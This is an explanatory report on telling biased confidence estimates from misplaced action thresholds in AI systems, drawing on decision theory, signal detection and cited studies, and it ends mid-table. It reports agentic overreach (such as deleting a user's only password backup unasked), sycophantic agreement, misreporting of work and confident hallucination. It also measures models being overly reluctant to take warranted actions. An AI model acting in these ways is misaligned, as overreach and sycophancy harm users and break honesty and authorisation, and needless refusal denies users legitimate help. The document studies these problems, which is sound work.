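# Telling Bad Beliefs from Bad Thresholds When AI Systems Act Overconfidently

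## What makes an AI system's action overconfident?

An AI system acts overconfidently when it goes ahead even though its chance of being right is too low, given the harm a mistake would do. The action can be stating something as fact, running a command on someone's computer, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Research on the problem draws on decision theory, the study of when a risk is worth taking, and on long-running psychological research into how people and animals judge their own decisions.

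*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each without a hedge, although Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model that replies "15 June" may have misjudged its own knowledge by giving that date a high chance of being right. Or it may have soundly judged the chance to be low and given the date anyway, in which case the fault lies in its decision to answer. The three dates contradict one another, which suggests that the model gave each a low chance, but this doesn't show whether that low chance affected its choice between answering and staying silent.

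A system's *estimate* is the probability it in effect assigns to its answer or action being right. This report uses "belief" to mean the same probability, without implying any inner conviction. The number need not appear in the system's output.

### From estimate to action

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, adopt a two-stage picture from research on human and animal decisions. The system first forms an answer and a confidence estimate. It then compares the estimate with a *threshold*, the lowest estimate at which it answers or acts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system abstains by declining, asking a question or handing the matter over. Kumaran and colleagues offer this as a description of the task the system solves and do not claim that a neural network contains two separate parts.

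The same description applies to software agents. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models an agent that either carries out its own decision or escalates it to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent makes this choice with every command it runs and every change it commits, since it could have stopped to ask.

Where the threshold ought to lie depends on the stakes. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. The *penalty* λ is thus the cost of a wrong answer, counted in units of the gain from a right one. A system with estimate p can expect this score from answering:

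p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Answering does at least as well as abstaining when that quantity is zero or more, which means when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule in this form. With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so a system breaks even when three out of four of its answers, or 75%, are right.

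| Penalty λ | Best threshold | Expected score from answering at an estimate of 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

The top row describes an ordinary exam with no deduction for errors, where a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that standard accuracy scores for language models work the same way. (Their 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. That is a slip: a penalty of 2 gives about 67%.)

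Acting on an estimate of 60% is sensible in two of the four rows and reckless in the other two, so whether an action is overconfident always depends on the penalty. The size of the mistake also varies. The expected score from answering is (1 + λ) times the amount by which the estimate exceeds the best threshold, and it is negative when the estimate falls below that threshold. With a penalty of 3, a system that answers at 70% loses 0.2 points on average, while one that answers at 20% loses 2.2.

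The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the decision threshold from the costs of the different errors. Elkan concludes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

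Elkan also explains why accounts that use different units can agree. Adding the same amount to every outcome, or multiplying every outcome by the same positive number, never changes the best decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for instance, assign no loss to a right action, a small loss to taking up a human's time and a larger loss to an error. Their best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the small loss to the large one, which is 75% when the loss from an error is four times the loss from an escalation. This agrees with the table, where 75% belongs to a penalty of 3. Compared with asking, a right action is one unit better and a wrong one is three units worse, so λ is 3.

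### Calibration and discrimination

This arithmetic assumes that the estimate is good, but an estimate can be good in one respect and bad in another. *Calibration* is how closely estimates match outcomes. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% estimate turn out right. *Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate right cases from wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values. For example, two imaginary systems might each answer 20 questions and get 12 right.

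| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 60% for all twenty answers | 95% for ten answers, 80% for the other ten |
| Outcomes | 12 of 20 right | 9 of 10 right at 95%, 3 of 10 right at 80% |
| Calibration | perfect | poor, with estimates too high in both groups |
| Discrimination | none | fairly good |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a system like A to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. The system's estimates are calibrated but nearly useless for choosing which questions to answer. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it answers everything and scores 12 − 8 = 4. With a penalty of 3, it abstains throughout and scores 0. It can never give the twelve right answers while withholding the eight wrong ones, because it assigns the same confidence to all of them.

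When the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, System B scores lower than it would by answering nothing. Both of its estimates clear the 75% threshold, so it answers every question and scores 12 − 24 = −12. Someone who knows its record can correct the estimates by hand, reading 95% as 90% and 80% as 30%. System B then answers only the first ten questions and scores 9 − 3 = 6. Elkan described a similar defect in real programs. Naive Bayesian classifiers, which are simple statistical programs for sorting cases into categories, tend to rank cases correctly but give them probabilities far too close to 0 or 1.

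A common measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, groups answers by their estimates and averages the gap between estimate and outcome. System A's error is zero. System B's is 27.5 points, the average of a 5-point gap in one group and a 50-point gap in the other.

Discrimination needs a different measure, usually AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. System B has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 63 pairs, lower confidence in 3, and equal confidence in 30. Ties count as half, so System B's AUROC is 78/96, or 0.81. System A's pairs are all ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect ranking scores 1.

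AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of right cases that score above it against the share of wrong cases that do, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model which inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, and the pencil correction to System B also leaves its AUROC at 0.81. A model can therefore have a respectable AUROC even if its estimates lead to ruinous decisions.

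### Four faults

A system's belief can fail through poor discrimination or a biased estimate. Its decision rule can fail because the threshold is wrong or because the system doesn't use its estimate. Suppose a museum's assistant answers visitors' questions about painters' birth dates. If the museum sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 3, the assistant should answer only when its confidence is at least 75%.

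When the assistant has *poor discrimination*, it is about 80% confident both in dates that appeared hundreds of times in its training text and in dates it made up from fragments, so no confidence cutoff can separate the two.

A *biased estimate* ranks cases correctly but is consistently too high or too low. Here the assistant rates famous painters above obscure ones, but it estimates an 80% chance of being right for painters whose dates it gets right 65% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that such a bias shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. A system whose estimates are 15 points too high and whose threshold is 75% acts exactly like one with accurate estimates and a threshold of 60%, so actions alone do not show whether the estimates or the threshold is at fault.

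An assistant whose estimates are accurate can still act badly if it has a *misplaced threshold*. Suppose it gives a date a 60% chance of being right, and such dates are right 60% of the time. It states the date because it answers whenever its estimate exceeds 50%, a cutoff that would suit a penalty of 1. It stays silent at 40%, so its actions do depend on its estimates. A threshold can also be too high. An assistant that stays silent at 85% withholds dates that the museum would want visitors to have.

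The remaining fault is an *estimate not used*. The assistant gives a date a 20% chance of being right, and would report that figure if a visitor asked, but the figure doesn't affect whether it answers. It may answer simply because the visitor asked for a date. Wang and colleagues measure this kind of gap with policy consistency, the share of cases in which a model's choice matches the one implied by its own stated confidence. A misplaced threshold also lowers that share, so a low score shows that the decision rule has failed but not how.

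The two failures of the rule are less distinct in practice than in the museum example. A real model with the same estimate of 70% may answer on one occasion and abstain on another. Kumaran and colleagues therefore define a model's threshold as the estimate at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. They also define a policy temperature, which measures how gradually the model's behaviour changes around that threshold. As the temperature rises, the estimate has less influence on whether the model answers, until it has none.

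A system can have several faults that hide each other. If its estimates and its threshold are both too high, it may behave sensibly until somebody corrects one of them.

### Three kinds of overconfident action

The birthday case is an example of *hallucination*, a term Kalai and colleagues use for plausible, confident falsehoods. The relevant estimate is the chance that the statement is true. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as wrong information given without appropriate qualification, so the wrong answer "possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" would be an error but not a hallucination. Their definition adds the hedged answer as a third option, besides answering outright and abstaining.

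*Agentic overreach* happens when an agent takes a step that the user's request did not authorise. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one deletes the backup too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives less drastic examples, in which an agent phones an airport although nobody requested a call, or reads a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

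Qu and colleagues stress that the problem here is authorisation, not skill, since the deletion works perfectly. The relevant estimate is the chance that the user would approve the step, and abstaining means stopping to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classes overreach as one of several "agentic delegation failures", along with misreporting what was done and running on without making progress.

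*Sycophantic agreement* occurs when a model endorses a user's mistaken claim, or drops a correct answer because the user objects. The relevant estimate is the chance that the user's claim is right, and the model could disagree or leave the point open instead of agreeing. As with the wrong birthday, there are two possible explanations. The user's insistence may have raised the model's estimate, or the estimate may have stayed low while the model agreed anyway.

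### Where an estimate might be found

Nobody can observe an estimate directly, but there are three main places to look for one. *Token probability* is the probability that the model's output layer gives to its answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). It suits multiple-choice questions but is harder to interpret when many differently worded answers would be right. *Stated confidence* is the probability or confidence level that the model reports in words. Anyone can ask for it, even if the company keeps the model's workings private. *Activations* are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs. Only people with access to the model itself can see these numbers and use them to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as correctness.

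These readings can disagree. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, observe that language models have no single reliable measure of uncertainty and that the available substitutes often give inconsistent results. The choice of reading matters most when a system is accused of ignoring its estimate. Wang and colleagues rely on stated confidence, but acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better.

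## Why does the action alone not reveal the fault?

An observer can work out the lowest true chance of success at which a system still acts by recording when it acts and later checking how often it was right. If that chance is too low, the system may overestimate its chance of success or use too low a threshold for acting. Even changing the penalty for being wrong may not show which is the cause.

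### Two faults with the same behaviour

The comparison is easiest in odds. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 and a 50% chance means odds of 1. When p reaches the best threshold, λ / (1 + λ), 1 − p is at most 1 / (1 + λ), and dividing the one by the other gives

p / (1 − p) ≥ λ

In other words, a system should act when its odds of being right are at least as large as the penalty.

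Now suppose that a system makes two mistakes. It multiplies its true odds by B, so a B above 1 means that it overrates its chances. It also multiplies the penalty by K, so a K below 1 means that it takes errors too lightly. It acts when B times the true odds is at least K times λ, which is the same as

true odds ≥ λK / B

In a sound system, B and K both equal 1. The rule uses B and K only through their ratio, K/B, so watching the system act can reveal that ratio but neither number by itself.

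In an imaginary example, System X triples its odds but counts the penalty correctly (B = 3, K = 1), while System Y estimates its odds accurately but counts each error at a third of the actual penalty (B = 1, K = 1/3). The ratio K/B is 1/3 for both. With a penalty of 3, they should act only when their chance of being right is at least 75%, but both act from 50%.

| True chance of being right | X's estimate (X acts from 75%) | Y's estimate (Y acts from 50%) | What both do |
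|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 20% | decline |
| 40% | 67% | 40% | decline |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | act |
| 60% | 82% | 60% | act |
| 80% | 92% | 80% | act |

Raising the penalty doesn't help tell X from Y. If it rises to 9, X waits until its inflated odds reach 9, which happens when the true odds are 3. Y counts the penalty of 9 as 3, so it also waits for true odds of 3. Both now act once the true probability reaches 75%, when they should wait for 90%, and they would also act at the same point as each other under any other penalty.

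This exact match depends on the form of the bias. It fails when the bias is a fixed number of percentage points, as in the model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. A system that adds 25 points to every estimate acts from 50% when the penalty is 3, just like Y, but from 65% when the penalty is 9, where Y acts from 75%. An observer who knew that the bias took this form could therefore learn something by changing the penalty. Without that knowledge, the observer could explain the same behaviour with accurate estimates and a stranger attitude to errors, one that counts a penalty of 3 as 1 and a penalty of 9 as about 1.9.

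Telling the systems their chance of being right does separate X from Y. Suppose the penalty is 3 and both learn that the chance is 60%, which means odds of 1.5. If each uses that figure instead of its own estimate, X declines because it needs odds of 3, while Y acts because it needs odds of only 1. This works only if the figure is between 50% and 75%, since both systems decline at 40% and both act at 80%.

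To tell X and Y apart, the supplied figure has to replace the system's own estimate. A hint that only adjusts the estimate isn't enough, because it can change both systems' behavior in the same way. For example, if the hint doubles the odds of being right, X and Y both then act on cases that had a 33% chance before it.

### The general result

Economists have known a version of this problem for decades, because they usually infer people's beliefs from their bets. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it wrong.

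*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives an example. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference means she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference means she gives him a 75% chance.

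The algebra behind the example is short. To value a bet, a person who maximises expected utility takes each possible state of the world, multiplies its probability by the utility of what the bet pays in that state, and adds up the products. Write μ(s) for the probability of state s and u(s) for the utility in that state. Now replace the probabilities with any others, μ′(s), that also give every state some chance, and rescale the utilities to

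u′(s) = u(s) × μ(s) / μ′(s)

Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so the person ranks every bet as before. Even an observer who knew the whole ranking could not tell which probabilities the person held.

The same step turns X into Y. When the true chance of being right is 50%, X believes it is 75%. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, X's probability-weighted utilities are 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75 for a wrong one. To keep these products the same with an accurate belief of 50%, the utilities must become +1.5 and −1.5. Dividing both by 1.5 changes no decision and gives +1 and −1, which are the utilities Y uses, since Y estimates the chance accurately but counts the penalty of 3 as 1.

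Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that a given sum is worth the same to a person whatever happens. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a tacit convention that the theory's axioms don't imply, so the probabilities derived from choices need not represent the person's beliefs. Leonard Savage, who built the standard version of the theory, wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" (quoted in Tsakas).

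The matching convention for an AI system is to assume that it takes the stated penalty at face value, so that K equals 1. Anyone who tests models on this assumption will attribute every overconfident action to a biased estimate, even when the cause is a bad threshold.

Mononen proves in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices often identify both beliefs and utilities when people depart from expected utility in certain ways. This helps only an observer who already knows which kind of departure is involved, and Tsakas notes that under some other departures, choices still can't separate beliefs from utilities.

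The ambiguity gets much worse when we assume less about how the agent reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. They explain behaviour using a reward function, which gives the value a person places on each action in each situation, and a "planner", which includes the person's biases and false beliefs and turns those values into behaviour. In these terms, X's only fault is in its planner, and Y's only fault is in its reward function.

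Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. They assume an observer who can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add no information.

The simplest explanation of a person's behavior need not be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite but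 acts against that desire. These results require a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. They argue that people must share them, since people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. The example of X and Y already contains strong assumptions of this kind, namely that both systems maximise an expected score and that each distorts it by a constant factor. These reduce the ambiguity from every conceivable goal to one unknown number, because anyone who knows K/B and then learns B also knows K.

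### Why radiologists disagree

The same question arises about doctors. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Some diagnose it much more often than others, and the standard interpretation is that this gap comes entirely from preferences, such as a greater fear of missing a case. Chan and colleagues also allowed for differences in skill. They relied on patients reaching radiologists almost at random, so that different radiologists saw similar mixes of patients.

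An invented example shows why this helps. Three radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays, and in each batch 100 patients have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Real cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 110 |
| C | 200 | 30 | 130 |

Preferences alone could explain the difference between A and B, because B catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. They can't explain why C misses more cases than A. If C were as skilled as A and just more willing to diagnose, C would miss fewer, so C must be worse at telling real cases from false ones. Comparing diagnosis rates alone would not have distinguished B from C.

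In Chan and colleagues' model, fitted to the real data, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Judging by the same model, radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. This gives less skilled radiologists a good reason to diagnose on weaker signs, since an X-ray that looks clear to them is less reassuring. Some apparent overcaution is therefore a sensible response to limited skill. Chan and colleagues find that policies that improve skill do better than a uniform guideline on when to diagnose.

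The study separates skill from preference, which is not quite the same as separating bad beliefs from bad thresholds. Suppose a radiologist ranks X-rays correctly but overestimates the chance of pneumonia in all of them. By the argument from odds, this radiologist would make the same diagnoses as a colleague who estimates the chances accurately but is unusually afraid of missing cases. A researcher could not tell the two apart even with random assignment and a full record of their errors.

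### What can break the tie

Telling a biased estimate from a misplaced threshold requires evidence beyond the system's ordinary choices. There are three main ways to get that evidence, and each needs its own assumption.

| Method | How X and Y differ at a penalty of 3 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a probability from outside | told 60%, X declines and Y acts | the system uses the figure in place of its own estimate |
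| Read the estimate separately | on cases with a true chance of 60%, X's estimate reads 82% and Y's reads 60% | the reading is the number on which the decision depends |
| Correct one stage and watch the behaviour | with its estimates corrected, X acts from 75%, while Y still acts from 50% | the correction leaves the other stage alone |

People often don't fully accept a probability they are given. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found that the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

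If X did something similar, the test could give the wrong result. Suppose X's own estimate is 82%, the supplied figure is 60%, and X takes a weighted average of the two. If X gives the supplied figure less than about 31% of the weight, the average stays above 75%. X then acts, and the tester wrongly concludes that its threshold is at fault.

The model's stated confidence or a probe might provide a separate measure of the estimate. Economists have been reluctant simply to ask people what they believe, Baccelli explains, because bets are meant to capture the beliefs people are prepared to act on. A model's report of its own confidence raises the same doubt, since it may differ from the estimate the model acts on.

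Changing one stage works only if the change corrects the estimates against real outcomes, for example by training each system on how often its past answers were right. If a tester simply cut both systems' odds to a third, both would act from 75%, and the tester still could not tell them apart. Correcting the estimates should lower X's and leave Y's where they are. But a system that learns about its many mistakes might also become more cautious in general, which would raise Y's threshold and make Y look like X.

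Tsakas proposes a fourth method for human subjects, which uses bets on a side issue. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial without knowing it. His wife knows that he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she doesn't care which he received. Money is therefore worth the same to her either way, so her bets on which he received do reveal her beliefs.

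Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. Let r be her overall estimate of his chance of recovery. Her beliefs have to average out to the known 50% chance that he got the drug, so 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, which makes r equal to 50%. Her estimate of his chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 40%, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. The method fails if the drug has side effects that matter to her, or if she thinks it makes no difference to his recovery. Tsakas acknowledges that the method replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend. The methods in the table do the same.

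### Does the difference matter if the behaviour is the same?

Someone might object that if X and Y always do the same thing, "biased estimate" and "misplaced threshold" are just two descriptions of one system. Early decision theorists had some sympathy with this view. According to Tsakas, they mainly wanted to predict choices, and any of the equivalent pairs of beliefs and utilities let them do that. The objection is correct for a system that will only ever face the same kind of case with the same information and instructions.

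AI systems rarely stay in such fixed conditions. Suppose an operator tells both systems to answer only when they are at least 75% sure, and both obey. X's estimate reaches 75% when its true chance of being right is 50%, so it carries on as before. Y's estimates are accurate, so it now waits until its true chance is 75%, which corrects its fault. Supplying accurate probabilities instead would correct X and leave Y unchanged.

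A wrong diagnosis can also do damage later. An operator who mistakes X for Y might tell X that the penalty for an error is 9 instead of 3. X would then answer only when its actual chance of being right was at least 75%, as it should. But if an update made X's estimates accurate, the old instruction would make it wait for 90%. It would then withhold answers with an 80% chance of being right, which are worth giving at the real penalty of 3.

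Sometimes people also want the estimate itself. In a case that Baccelli adapts from Aumann's letters to Savage, a woman needs a dangerous operation and her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure. To decide whether to have it, she wants to know what he thinks her chances are, and predicting how he would bet would not help her. Users who ask an AI system how sure it is are in a similar position. On questions where both systems are right 60% of the time, X would report 82% and Y would report 60%, if each gave its estimate honestly.

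## Can the model tell good cases from bad, or is it too ready to act?

Systems X and Y behave alike because they rank their cases equally well. A system that ranks cases badly leaves a different record, just as radiologist C's errors showed less skill. Signal detection theory summarises this record in two numbers, one for how well a system separates cases and one for how readily it acts. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), a book about how people detect faint signals.

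### Hits, false alarms and two curves

Suppose an assistant can call a tool or hold back, and someone later establishes which choice was right. The evidence for acting is usually stronger in cases where acting is right than in cases where it is wrong, but the two groups overlap. The theory assumes that the evidence in each group follows a bell curve, that both curves have the same spread, and that the system acts whenever the evidence passes a fixed point, called the *criterion*.

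An observer sees two rates. The hit rate H is how often the system acts when it should, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it acts when it should not. To get from these rates to the curves, measure evidence in units of their spread, starting from the point midway between their centres. If the centres are d′ apart, they lie at +d′/2 and −d′/2. Let c be the position of the criterion, and let z turn a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Then

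z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting one line from the other gives d′, and adding them gives c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The *sensitivity* d′ measures how well the system tells good cases from bad. It is zero when the two curves coincide and the system acts equally often in both kinds of case. The criterion c is positive when the system needs more evidence to act than the midpoint between the curves, which researchers call conservative, and negative when it needs less, which they call permissive.

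Here are two imaginary models with the same sensitivity, along with how either would perform with its criterion at the midpoint. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of case. The scores assume 100 cases of each kind.

| | Permissive model | Conservative model | Either model with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
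| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 | 0 |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | −60 | 20 | −4 |

These models would rank equally on a leaderboard, but with a penalty of 1, the permissive model should act less often and the conservative one more often. Either change raises accuracy by about four points, and any further gain requires a higher d′.

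*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two models with similar balanced accuracy on When2Call, a test of whether models call a tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. The Gemma model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

The midpoint is the best place for the criterion only when the penalty is 1 and the two kinds of case are equally common. Evidence at position x multiplies the odds that acting is right by e^(d′x), so the best criterion is

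c = ln(λ / prior odds) / d′

where the prior odds are the odds before the system sees any evidence. With an even mix, a penalty of 3 and a d′ of 1.28, this gives +0.86. The "conservative" model in the table, at +0.64, is then slightly too ready to act.

### What the two numbers leave open

The main limit of the criterion, c, is that it mixes biased estimates with misplaced thresholds, as X and Y show. With a penalty of 3, both act once their true chance of being right reaches 50%. If right and wrong cases are equally common, that point is the midpoint between the curves, so both systems have a c of zero, while the best value is +0.86. Multiplying the odds by B and the penalty by K adds ln(K/B)/d′ to c, so c alone can't show how much of the shift came from each. c is also affected by any bias toward a particular answer word. A model that tends to say "No" will look conservative when the question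 is "Should I act?", whatever probability it estimates.

Signal detection therefore isolates one failure of belief, poor discrimination, and leaves the other, a biased estimate, mixed up with the decision rule.

A low d′ calculated from a system's actions doesn't necessarily mean its estimates are poor. A system that answers every question regardless of its estimate has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero even if its estimates are excellent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap between models' internal information and their answers when asking them whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes trained on the models' activations separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. In pilot work, the confidence ratings of GPT-5.4-mini gave an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34. Laubrock points out that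 a reluctance to say "AI" couldn't reverse the ranking, because it would affect all texts alike and leave their order unchanged.

The assumption of equal spread also matters, because without equal spread d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Suppose a system's evidence has centre 0 and spread 1 in wrong cases, and centre 1.5 and spread 1.5 in right cases. A threshold of 0 gives a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, so d′ is 1.0. A threshold of 1.5 gives rates of 0.50 and 0.07, so d′ rises to 1.5, although the system is no better at telling cases apart. AUROC avoids this problem by covering every threshold, but it needs a graded score for each case, which a record of actions alone doesn't contain.

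### Measuring readiness to act on a fixed scale

On an ordinary benchmark, c depends on the designers' choice of examples, which determines where the midpoint lies, so zero on one benchmark need not correspond to zero on another. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT to provide a scale with a fixed zero. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, then asks whether using the tool is wise.

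A rule computes the answer. It gives the situation a whole number v, with 0 as the normal state, and gives the tool a direction and a strength from 1 to 3. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

evidence score = |v| − |v after using the tool|

"Yes" is right only when the score is above zero. The questions pair two tools with two opposite states, as in this example:

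| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | +2, yes | −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (v = +3) | −2, no | +3, yes |

The right answer to each humidifier question depends on the room, so knowing what a humidifier does is not enough to answer both. Some questions score exactly zero. For example, an ice bath takes someone from slightly hot to slightly cold, so the rule answers "No".

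The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer "Yes". Language models supplied the tools' properties, and the rule determined the answers from them. A model from outside the project assigned the same strength to only about two thirds of a sample of tools. When Dong and colleagues simulated labelling errors at this rate of disagreement, the ranking of models barely changed and the measured criteria moved slightly towards acting. Mislabelled tools therefore can't explain the reluctance to act that the researchers later found.

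For each model they fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, and a positive τ means the model outputs "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

The 44 open models tested had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sensitivity mostly grew with size within a family. In the Qwen3 family, sensitivity (a) rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion could be estimated well for 21 models answering without a reasoning step, and 18 of these were too reluctant to act. The median "Yes" rate was 47% for helpful actions and 15% for harmful ones. A model with exactly those rates would have a d′ of 0.96 and a c of +0.56.

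The size of τ is less reliable than its sign. In nine of the 21 models, the "Yes" rate never reached 50% at any score, so τ comes from a fitted curve that crosses 50% where the data do not. The models also responded to whether the score was negative but hardly at all to its size. The median "Yes" rate rose from 13% at a score of −1 to 40% at 0, but was only 46% at +3. Setting the boundary at zero also means counting a missed opportunity and a harmful action as equally bad. If harm were worse, a model unsure of a tool's effect would have good reason to hold back.

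Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had similar accuracy but τ values of opposite sign. Release 2501 had an accuracy of 61% and a τ of +2.18, while the newer release 2506 had an accuracy of 64% and a τ of −1.10. The published rates imply that 2501 approved about 44% of warranted actions and 22% of unwarranted ones, while 2506 approved about 76% and 48%. Anyone who upgraded after checking only accuracy would have more than doubled the approval rate for unwarranted actions.

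Letting a model reason before it answers can also move the criterion. In Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning lowered τ from +2.67 to +1.57 but did not improve sensitivity. Reasoning led this model to accept a rivet gun for a very loose joint, but it still rejected one for a jammed joint. Reasoning significantly raised sensitivity only in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

Dong and colleagues tested how much of the reluctance came from a bias toward the word "No". They asked 16 models reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means act. Suppose the threshold on the evidence is t and this bias adds b. The criterion is then t + b with the ordinary wording and t − b with the reversed wording, so half their sum is t and half their difference is b.

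| Model | Criterion, ordinary wording | Threshold on the evidence (t) | Liking for "No" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Qwen3.5-27B answered "Yes" to few questions under either wording, so its apparent caution was almost entirely a tendency to answer "No". The same was true of GLM-4-32B and two other Qwen3.5 models. The remaining 12 models stayed conservative after correcting for this tendency. For them, t still combines any bias in the estimate with any misplacement of the threshold.

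### Is the criterion a trait of the model?

Within FLIPACT, the criterion looks like a stable property of each model. When the questions are split in half, both halves rank the models in nearly the same order. At least 15 of the 16 models also remained conservative under each of five rewordings that kept "Yes" as the answer for acting. Dong and colleagues compared FLIPACT with four other benchmarks, using 18 models whose results were reliable enough. The table gives the correlations, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

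| Benchmark | What counts as acting | Sensitivity | Criterion |
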